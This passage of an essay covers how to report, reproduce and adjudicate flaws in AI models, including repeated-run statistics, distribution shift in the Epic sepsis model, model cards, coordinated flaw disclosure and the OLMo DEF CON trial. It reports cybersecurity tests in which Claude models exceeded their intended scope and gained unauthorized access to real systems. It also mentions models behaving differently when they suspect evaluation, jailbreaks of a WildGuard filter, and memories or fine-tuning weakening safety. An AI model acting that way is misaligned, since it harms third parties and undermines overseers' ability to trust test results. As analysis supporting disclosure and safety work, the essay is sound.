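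It makes sense to vary the seed, the time of day and the server between tries, and to use the same product as the reporter. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) say in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that this happens occasionally. The AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseeing models is getting harder more generally.

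### What a report should record

A report should include the model version, the access route, the settings, the date and the full transcript, so that someone else has a fair chance of repeating the failure. It should also include how many runs the reporter made and how many of them failed. Much of this information also appears in the standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel describe, and in what developers told Longpre and colleagues they need.

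A dated identifier specifies the model version better than the product's name, since a vendor can put a new model behind the old name. The access route matters because a failure in an app may not occur through the API, as in the Claude Code case. The report should give the date, time and time zone of the failure so that the vendor can look up which version and system prompt were in use and perhaps find the conversation in its logs.

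The settings in a request can be misleading because a service may ignore them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a request sent to GPT-5.5 through a service that forwards requests to many vendors. The request set the temperature to 1.5, which the model doesn't support, but the service returned a normal answer with no error message. According to DeepSeek's documentation, temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that other reasoning models reject a temperature of 0. The reporter can record only the requested settings, so the vendor has to supply the ones that were applied.

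The transcript needs to include the whole conversation, with any files and search results, because the model's answer may depend on any of it. The reporter should normally start a new conversation for each repetition of a prompt. Otherwise, earlier answers become part of the model's input, and the runs aren't independent. If a failure appears only after a long exchange, the reporter has to repeat the entire exchange.

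The report should count every run except the one that prompted it, which is best left out because there would have been no report if it had gone well. The report should also state the rule for deciding which answers were failures, since even careful judges disagree. When Larsen had two models judge the same answers from Llama, one found changing labels for 32% of the requests and the other for 27%.

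A confidence interval shows how much the count can tell the vendor. With $x$ failures in $n$ runs, the observed rate is $\hat p=x/n$. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, contains every possible true rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the observed rate if $p$ is the true rate. The interval therefore consists of the values of $p$ that would make the observed rate fairly unsurprising, and about 95% of intervals computed this way should contain the true rate.

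Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. AISI had asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%. If the true rate is 21%, ten new runs would all be clean about one time in ten. If it is 11%, they would all be clean about three times in ten, so ten clean runs would be weak evidence against the original finding.

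A good report on a failure that occurs 5% of the time can be short. For example, the reporter could write that they sent the attached prompt 200 times between 14 and 16 October to a named model version through the API, using a new conversation each time, a temperature of 1 and no system prompt. Ten answers violated the policy, a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. A vendor could tell from this that 20 tries are too few to reproduce the failure reliably.

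Many people who notice a failure can't do this, some because they can't afford to. Cattell and colleagues would accept a submission with only one sample, which seems right for an initial report if the vendor then does the repeated runs. They also suggest a structured reporting mechanism similar to telemetry, the automatic collection of data from a product in use. A report button in a chat app could attach the version, the settings in effect and the hidden instructions, which ordinary users can't reliably find out. The user would only have to explain what went wrong.

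### Keeping the evidence and running it again

Anyone who doubts Fort's report about OpenSSL can download an old release and test it years later. With a hosted model, usually only the vendor has the old version, and Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders can no longer reproduce a problem once the vendor has dealt with it. An unrelated update can have a similar effect if it makes the failure rarer before the vendor responds to the report. A vendor who then tries the prompt 59 times without seeing the failure has tested only the new version, not the one in the report.

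The reporter should therefore make the repeated runs and save them before contacting the vendor, or soon afterwards, unless the runs themselves would be harmful. The vendor should save the model version, system prompt and relevant logs when a report arrives, before deciding whether it is valid. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to preserve because a reporter can keep an exact copy. The reporter still has to record the software and settings used to run the model.

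Outsiders can sometimes detect that a hosted model has changed, even if they can't get the old one back. Some services return token probabilities along with the text. These vary slightly from run to run, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that repeated measurements can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. A reporter could save the probabilities for a few fixed prompts and check later whether the vendor was still testing the same model. However, in the paper's tests of one large gateway, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned token probabilities.

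Stored transcripts can also reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. A misconfiguration had connected some cybersecurity tests of Claude models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this one occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't identify the missed transcripts until August. Without stored transcripts, it would have had to rely on the same behaviour recurring in new runs.

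Cattell and colleagues propose that the vendor keep the samples used as evidence in accepted reports as a permanent test. A program would rerun them periodically and on later versions of the model. This is useful because a failure that disappears in one version may return in another. Software companies do much the same with regression tests, which check that an old bug hasn't come back, although a software test normally runs once and either passes or fails.

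For a model, the program has to send each stored prompt many times and compare the number of failures with the earlier count. If a vendor stored 200 reports and ran each report's prompt 59 times, every new version would produce 11,800 answers to judge. Most vendors would need an automatic judge, and replacing that judge could change the failure count in a way that looks like a change in the model. The program can guard against this by having the new judge score the old transcripts too.

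Fewer runs are enough for some purposes. Larsen recommends one to ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, to establish whether a model usually refuses. But ten runs would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs 60% of the time, so a new version of the model could easily pass a ten-run test even if the reported failure were as common as before.

### The comparison with race conditions

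Programmers have dealt with intermittent bugs in ordinary software for decades. For example, a banking program might receive two requests to withdraw £80 from an account containing £100. For each request, it reads the balance, checks that it is large enough and then writes the new balance. If it reads the balance for both requests before writing a new balance for either, both checks pass and the bank pays out £160. This is a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. The two requests may have to arrive within a thousandth of a second of each other, so a tester could try hundreds of times without seeing the bug.

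Good maintainers keep such a report open even after a few clean runs. They ask for logs and details of the machine, then run the program thousands of times under heavy load. They know a low failure rate is little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Model vendors could adopt all of this. The formula for repeated tries and the warning about runs that aren't independent apply to both kinds of failure.

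Some intermittent failures of AI products are ordinary software bugs. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse from time to time, and the model's normal variability helped to hide them. The Decoder reports that some requests went to the wrong servers and that the symptoms differed between platforms and models, which made the causes hard to find. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

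A race condition becomes much easier to handle once someone has found its cause. The bank's programmer can insert a pause between reading and writing the balance, which will make the bug appear almost every time. A lock fixes the bug by making the second withdrawal wait until the first has finished. Other programmers can read the code and see why the error can no longer happen, so they don't have to rely on a long series of clean tests.

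Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation in language models' output comes mostly from changes in batch size. Engineers can eliminate this variation. They have often explained it as a race, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first, but the usual calculations that produce an answer involve no such race.

Eliminating randomness wouldn't remove a flaw in the model. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to a question, a vendor could hold the random seed and the arithmetic constant so that each wording of the question always gets the same answer. Most wordings would then always get a safe answer, but perhaps one in twenty would always get the dangerous one. The vendor could reliably reproduce the failure for any of those wordings, but would still have no equivalent of the missing lock that a developer can add to fix a race condition.

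## Failures that depend on data and on the place of use

A vendor can repeat a reporter's test thousands of times and never see the failure if it uses different data from the reporter. When the inputs a model receives in use differ from its training examples, the model may start to fail even though nobody has changed its code or parameters. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early NIST handwriting-recognition competition. Census workers had written the training samples, but the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems that had error rates under 1% on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'.

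### What can change

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the right answer. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives how often each pair occurs in a given place, and one can split it in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

*Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift from other forms of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between input and answer, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. A spam filter trained on English mail would face this if its owner gained customers in Wales who write in Welsh.

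In label shift, the share of inputs with each answer, $P(Y)$, changes, as when spam grows from a tenth of all mail to half. In concept drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. For example, an unexpected invitation to a video call might have been a likely scam one year and ordinary office mail a few years later.

Inputs can change even when the things they describe do not. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues used the intensive-care records of one American hospital to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained models on records from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has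 an AUC of 1.

One model's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.53 on records from 2017 to 2019. In October 2015 the hospital had switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, which were not in the model's training data. The AUC of a model trained without diagnosis codes fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so most of the first model's drop came from the change in codes.

### A good classifier where cases are rare

Suppose a model screens patients for a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves alone, is 95%. If a share $\pi$ of the patients are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

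$$\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 ill patients in every 10,000, along with 450 healthy ones, so 67% of its alarms are right. At a hospital where 1% have it, the model flags 90 of the 100 ill patients in every 10,000, along with 495 healthy ones, so only 15% of its alarms are right. Staff there have to check six or seven flagged patients to find one who is ill, and they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

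The overall error rate would not reveal this problem. The model makes 550 mistakes at the first hospital and 505 at the second, so it would seem to work slightly better at the second. The calculation assumes that only the prevalence differs, but ill patients at the second hospital may also have milder or more unusual symptoms, which would change the sensitivity too.

Security products have the same weakness. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term "spatial bias" for tests in which the ratio of malicious to harmless samples matches no realistic deployment. Cattell and colleagues' example malware detector raises one false alarm per thousand harmless files. In a test where half the files were malicious, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct, but on a network where one file in 10,000 is malicious, only about 8% would be.

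### Which version is affected, and who is at fault

Both hospitals run the same version of the screening model. An advisory listing affected versions would include it, and would alarm staff at the first hospital about a product that works well there.

Fault depends on what the vendor and the hospital said and did. A vendor who advertised that two out of three alarms are right, without giving the prevalence behind that figure, misled the second hospital. If the vendor published the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence in its tests, the hospital could have worked out the 15% before buying. But the prevalence may have fallen after the hospital installed the model, perhaps because a new clinic took over the riskiest patients. In that case, nobody made a mistake at the time of sale, though the hospital should probably have noticed the growing share of false alarms.

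Spring and colleagues argue that a vulnerability lies where a system meets its environment, so a change in the environment can create one. Buildings were not vulnerable to aircraft before there were aircraft. Likewise, stickers on stop signs were not a security problem for machine learning until people began to build self-driving cars. The same image classifier could have misread a stickered sign before then, but the mistake could not have sent a car through a junction.

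Attackers can also produce a shift on purpose. Spring and colleagues suggest that a limit on false alarms or misses could count as a product's security policy, which an attacker would violate by sending many inputs of a normally rare kind. The customer would then have a vulnerability even if all the vendor's tests on normal traffic were accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. The team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use once treatment has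 begun.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had claimed. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

Prevalence alone can't explain the lower AUC, because that measure compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, however many of each there are. The main reason is that the two sides counted different things as a right answer. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset of each case to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for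 early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a later study led the university to suspect the same problem with the data.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That difference would have made an ordinary vulnerability report awkward, because Epic could have repeated its own evaluation, got the same figures and truthfully answered that it could not reproduce the problem.

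Hospitals learned of the finding from a medical journal in June 2021 and from the press. Tech Brew (2021) described the model as correct 63% of the time, which isn't what an AUC of 0.63 means. It also reported Epic's reply that the study lacked the validation and tuning organisations must do before deploying the model. That is a fair point about deployers' duties, but a hospital that bought the model based on the published figures had little reason to expect such a large gap.

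Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022, using an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second.

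### The same model at other hospitals and in other months

The model's performance varied between hospitals, so Michigan's result does not show how well it works everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers thought that sepsis might be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

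The model's behaviour also changed suddenly within the same hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients who set off an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

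The alert counts don't establish the conclusion in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* that the pandemic made the tool ineffective. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were right. They point out that even accurate alerts can be a burden when staff are short.

The second version performs better, but its performance still depends on the site. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

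| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

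### Shift in language models

Thomas and colleagues found that the age of the test data still affects how well large language models perform, even though these models have seen far more varied data than a sepsis model has. They tested two fixed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions from different years. On later material, both models did better at answering questions about news articles and worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites.

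Researchers tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated examples. The older an evaluation was, the less accurately it predicted a model's score in the following year. On a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large when the evaluation was twelve months old as when it was one month old. A vendor that publishes a failure rate should therefore give the date of the test data as well as the date of the test.

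A change of users can affect a model's performance more than the passage of time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned small open models on real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They trained each model on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested it on prompts from another. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were better than those of a model trained on prompts from the same period, group or region as the test prompts.

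Models trained on data from the wrong region lost 88% of these comparisons and won 1%, and the results were nearly the same for models trained on data from the wrong user group (88% lost, 2% won). A gap in time had a much weaker effect (44% lost, 37% won), perhaps because the models compared in those tests shared many training prompts.

The paper's headline figure of a 73% average loss is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. The study simulated deployment, and its largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Some heavy users had sent the same template repeatedly, which may have given a competing model trained on the same group an easy advantage. The results are good evidence that a company's specialised assistant may serve new customers worse than old ones, but weaker evidence about large general assistants.

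### Copies that differ between customers

Many companies fine-tune a vendor's model, which means training it further on their own examples. This turns the vendor's parameters $\theta$ into new parameters $\theta_c$ that may be unique to one customer. For example, all four health systems in the 2026 validation of the second Epic model had tuned it on their own past patients. "Version 2" may thus refer to a different model at each organisation that uses it, and the study could not show how well the untuned model works.

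Fine-tuning can introduce a flaw that the vendor's own copy doesn't have. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety features even when the new examples are harmless. Its effect on safety is hard to predict. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical family consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The suggested reason is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

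The vendor can't necessarily recreate a customer's fine-tuned model, even with the customer's data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends fine-tuning a model several times and testing it under various settings to get a robust estimate of its safety. But investigating a single reported failure requires the customer's actual parameters, which the vendor may have if the fine-tuning took place on its servers. If the customer tuned an open-weight model on its own machines, the vendor doesn't have those parameters to examine.

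Personalisation can have a similar effect without changing any parameters, because an assistant's stored notes about its user become part of the model's input. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made assistants substantially less safe by leading the model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For example, an assistant with a stored note that its user works in a pharmacy might answer a question about lethal doses that it would refuse without that note.

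The experiments covered single text requests to assistants without tools, so they don't give a rate for longer conversations or for agents. But a vendor who tests such a report from a new account won't have the input that caused the failure. The reporter would have to share the stored memories, and may not want to, since these could include details about health, family or work.

### Software that fails only in some configurations

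Software faults can also depend on the place of use. Spring and colleagues give the example of a Linux computer whose administrator has accidentally let every user write to the directory of basic system programs. Any user could then replace those programs with malicious ones. Linux itself has no flaw here, and such mistakes don't normally receive CVE identifiers. Even when a product has an identified vulnerability, some installations may be safe because of their settings, just as the way Ubuntu compiled OpenSSL limited the effect of Fort's overflow to a crash.

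Software can also break over time without being changed. Programs that stored years as two digits worked for decades and then risked treating 2000 as 1900. Security advisories have long been able to describe the conditions a failure depends on, for instance that a server is vulnerable only if a certain feature is switched on.

The conditions that a software vulnerability depends on are easier to work with because they are usually either present or absent. An administrator can check a directory's permissions with one command, and they stay the same until somebody changes them. A hospital can't look up whether its patients differ too much from those in a model's training data, because the difference is a matter of degree. It can also grow as patients, doctors and laboratory equipment change, even if the people who run the computers change nothing.

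### From affected versions to affected conditions

A notice about such a flaw has to describe the conditions under which the model fails. For the first Epic model, the notice could have stated that Michigan set alerts at a score of 6, that about 7% of its hospital stays involved sepsis, and that the evaluation ignored scores from after treatment began. Under those conditions, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Another hospital could compare its own threshold, patients and definition of sepsis with Michigan's, and would know what to measure if they differed.

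A list by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, which Mayo Clinic Platform summarises, could help in writing such notices. It gives 14 ways medical data can shift, grouped into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. A new X-ray scanner, for example, is a change in technology, and the model's vendor is unlikely to know which of its customers have bought one.

The deployer is often the only party that can see the failure, because it alone has both the model's outputs and the patients' later diagnoses, but even the deployer may see it late. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) handles this delay by monitoring on two schedules. If right answers arrive after a delay $\tau$, at time $t$ the deployer can calculate accuracy only up to $t-\tau$, but it can check the inputs immediately. A hospital can also check the number of alerts immediately. Michigan's nurses could tell within weeks that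 there were too many, but finding out how many were false would have taken longer.

A small deployer may also have too few cases to estimate a model's sensitivity with any confidence, which takes roughly 100 patients who are ill. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital that screens 20 new patients a day needs about 500 days to find that many. Several hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their counts. The four systems in the 2026 validation did this without sharing any patient data, by each running the same analysis and combining the results.

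Using the model can also distort the record. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, which are part of the definition of a sepsis case. The model would then seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant change.

A single notice can't replace this monitoring. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* says that single-task medical models are certain to get worse after deployment because patients and outcomes always change. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* distinguishes such local changes from the vendor's updates to a model and suggests that the two may need different monitoring. Some hospitals may prefer to freeze the model version, which *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound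 Report Processing* advises them to consider. Freezing guards against unexpected updates, but the model can still get worse if the hospital's mix of patients changes, for example when it opens a cancer ward.

The most useful notice would therefore specify what deployers should keep measuring and what values should prompt them to act. For a sepsis model, deployers might count alerts every week, check a sample against later diagnoses every month, and name someone who can switch the alerts off.

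## Deciding what the model was supposed to do

A vendor and a reporter can agree on what a model does, how often and under which conditions, and still disagree about whether it is a flaw. This seldom happens with a buffer overflow. OpenSSL's developers never had to promise that an oversized input wouldn't crash a mail server, because nearly everyone who runs a mail server agrees, without writing it down, that strangers must not be able to crash it. With a trained model, the complaint is more often that it fails at its purpose, which may be unwritten or disputed. Some models have so many uses that almost any bad output could count as a failure.

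### Purposes that are hard to pin down

Suppose a social network promises to remove posts that incite violence and to treat political parties alike. Supporters of two parties each write a million posts, of which 3,000 from the first party and 1,000 from the second incite violence. A perfect filter would remove three times as many posts from the first party. To remove equal numbers, it would have to leave up 2,000 posts that incite violence or take down 2,000 harmless ones. Cattell and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy one stated intent while violating another. The first party's supporters could accurately report the number of posts removed, but whether they had found a flaw would depend on whether "alike" means applying the same rule to every post or removing the same share of each party's posts. The network may never have specified which it meant.

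A claim of demographic neutrality has similar problems. One sample promise in the paper is that an image generator is "free of demographic bias", and another is that it shows people in each profession at the demographic rates of the United States. The second promise would settle a complaint that nearly all the generated surgeons are men, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who considers copying an existing imbalance a bias, or a user in Kenya who has no reason to want American proportions.

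Even the numerical promise needs a tolerance. If women make up 30% of a profession and the generator draws a woman with exactly that probability, a test of 1,000 images will show between 27% and 33% women about 19 times in 20. If the card allows for no error, a strict reader could call any result other than exactly 30% a violation. Cattell and colleagues would let the people judging a flaw report decline to recognise it if the error is within industry standards, but this assumes that such standards exist.

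A claim can also hold for every group tested but fail for another group. In another of their examples, an independent auditor verifies that a model is unbiased, and people later find that it is biased against a group the auditor didn't test. Members of that group need to know, the vendor deserves a chance to correct the model, and the auditor should test more groups next time.

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in refusing harmful requests. Developers release such models for others to adapt. Cattell and colleagues contrast a base model from the French company Mistral, released with a sparse model card, with Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive one. The same harmful answer could be a reportable flaw in Llama 2 and expected behaviour in Mistral's model. If a company built a homework helper for children on the base model without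 adding safeguards, the flaw would be in the homework helper. That division of responsibility seems fair, but a parent who sees the answer probably can't tell which model the homework helper uses or what its card says.

Software vendors have these arguments too. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other programs on the computer may then run some of those files. Under its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic holds the user who turns the mode on responsible and doesn't consider this a vulnerability. A security researcher could reasonably disagree. Such cases are unusual among software reports but common with trained models.

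### The coordinated flaw disclosure proposal

Under coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD), which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, reports are judged against the product's own documentation. The reporter argues that the model's behaviour contradicts what its vendor wrote, whereas someone requesting a CVE identifier argues that a weakness fits a general definition of a vulnerability.

The vendor therefore has to first publish a card that states the intent and scope of the whole system. The intent covers the system's purpose, target audience and expected performance, with as many precise measures as possible. In the sample card for a malware detector, the vendor counts adware as malicious. If a reporter shows that adware gets through at a high rate, the vendor can't reply that adware isn't malware.

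The scope sets the limits of intended use, mainly by excluding known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. The malware-detection vendor might admit that its model can't handle packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents are hard to recognise.

A reporter then submits a set of samples, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that those outputs contradict the card. The vendor first checks whether the samples show what the report describes, and rejects the report on technical grounds if they don't. Next it decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. It would reject a report about packed malware as out of scope. It would also reject a report that the detector blocks adware, since the detector is meant to block it. The vendor can also ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.

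If a vendor rejects a report in ordinary CVD, the reporter can usually only publish the problem and argue about it in public. CFD would let the reporter appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data, and would decide with the vendor how much the reporter may see. If the data refuted the report, the dispute could end there; otherwise the panel would recognise the flaw, and the vendor would be expected to start work on it. In software disclosure, the CVE Program already has a way to escalate disputes, and the bug bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation.

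The last part of the proposal covers general-purpose models, which have more uses than a card can list. Cattell and colleagues would add a "common use" clause. When a use passed some threshold, such as a share of users or number of deployments, the vendor would have to add it to the card at the next regular review. If a report concerned an unlisted use, the panel would assess whether the use was common, and then how severe and widespread the harm was. After consulting the vendor about technical constraints, it could accept the report, recommend a change to the card, suggest interim measures, or decide that the public should know about the problem even though it was out of scope.

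### Who writes the card and who pays the panel

A vendor can limit which flaw reports it has to accept by promising nothing about its model. One of the sample scope statements reads, "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." That is an honest description of a research release, but the maker of a popular assistant could adopt it too and reject most reports. A vendor with a long and careful model card would give reporters many more grounds for a report, so the process would place the greatest burden on the most forthcoming companies.

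Customers may avoid a product with an empty model card, and a panel could consider evidence of intent beyond the card. Cattell and colleagues note that people generally understand what a product is intended to do from its description and community feedback. If a company advertised its assistant as a maths tutor, a panel could hold the company to that even if the card said "for entertainment only".

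The common-use clause is meant as a safeguard here, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold, and usually only the vendor knows what people use a hosted model for. Perhaps nobody knows this for an open-weight model, because it runs on other people's computers.

Somebody also has to appoint the panel and pay it. If vendors do, the adjudicators depend on the companies they judge. If a government does, it would be ruling on whether a social network treats the opposition fairly, which many people would find worse. Charging reporters fees would keep out most of the people who notice flaws. The paper suggests that the expert panels policymakers have proposed for auditing AI systems could also hear appeals. It expects the work to be light, because vendors and reporters settle most CVE cases directly. That may be optimistic, since engineers are less likely to disagree about an unchecked copy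 than people are about political neutrality. Vendors would also have to agree to all this, since the proposal leaves its implementation to them.

### The trial on OLMo

The OLMo trial at DEF CON in 2024 tested this proposal. The organisers wrote a new model card for OLMo with claims it couldn't meet, so that there would be plenty to contradict. According to the card, OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model, and a second model, WildGuard, prevented harmful uses by screening requests and answers.

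McGregor and colleagues describe a rubric that required a report to be significant, to be supported by its evidence, and to show behaviour inconsistent with the documentation. The vendor's panel had members from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, and from the UL Research Institutes, which worked with the Allen Institute on safety. Over two days, the panel treated each of the 200 reports as a small piece of scientific peer review, starting with the checks that took the least effort.

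Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, who took the participants' side and discussed problems with the panel. The CFD paper had proposed that independent experts mediate disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe no body that could overrule the vendor's panel. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about cards, submissions and review, but very little about appeals.

The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Most reports were about getting past WildGuard, and some described jailbreaks that the safety programme had not accounted for. One participant with a background in policy research instead noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with errors and invented material. The institute had disclaimed this use in another document, which the participants had not received. The panel accepted the report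 and added the disclaimer to the card.

The immediate remedy for this flaw was a change to the documentation, and the model could still give bad legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who cited invented cases. That depends on people reading the model card, which a company building a product on OLMo may well do but a lawyer in a hurry probably won't.

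McGregor and colleagues call this approach "denylisting": the vendor allows every use and forbids the ones that turn out to be unsafe. Under "allowlisting", the vendor names the uses it supports, and people should assume it supports no others. Safety engineers usually do something like allowlisting, collecting evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. An allowlist would tell customers more about what the vendor had tested, but because it covers few uses, the vendor could cite it to turn away reports about all the others. McGregor and colleagues expect the best answer to combine the two approaches.

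It was also hard to say which system the reports were about. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. The panel was already processing reports when it discovered that this set-up was more permissive than expected. Many reports therefore reflected how the two models were joined, which the participants couldn't see.

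Other disputes were about harm. The same answer might be dangerous or useful depending on why the user wanted it, and a picture of a religious figure that is taboo in one country may be welcome in another. Judging some reports required special knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described something illegal. The panel could consult legal and other experts, and most of its reporters were hackers with similar interests. A vendor with ordinary customers should expect more varied reports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

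Some of the difficulties came from haste. The organisers had three months to prepare and had to combine four existing pieces of software. Many participants didn't know what an acceptable report looked like, and a public list of accepted reports would have helped them. These problems seem fairly easy to avoid next time, unlike the disagreements about what counts as harm.

### What company programmes accept

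Most AI companies have not gone nearly as far as the OLMo trial. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. Policies were more likely to accept problems that resembled familiar computer security issues. The acceptance rate was 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71% for prompt injection, but only 45% for harmful outputs, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (confident false statements). Most of the real incidents in the study's comparison involved unsafe content, which these policies often leave out.

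A person might want to report any of three kinds of problem. A security bug is a fault in the company's software or accounts. A safeguard bypass is a method, such as a jailbreak, for getting help that the safeguards should prevent. Unwanted content is a bad answer that the model gives without being attacked, such as one that cites an invented court case.

| Company | Security bugs | Safeguard bypasses | Unwanted content |
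|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public bounty | Biology, by application; hijacking of agents, in a public bounty | Only with a direct path to harm, case by case |
| Anthropic | Public bounty | Biology, by application or public form; cybersecurity, open to anyone | By email |
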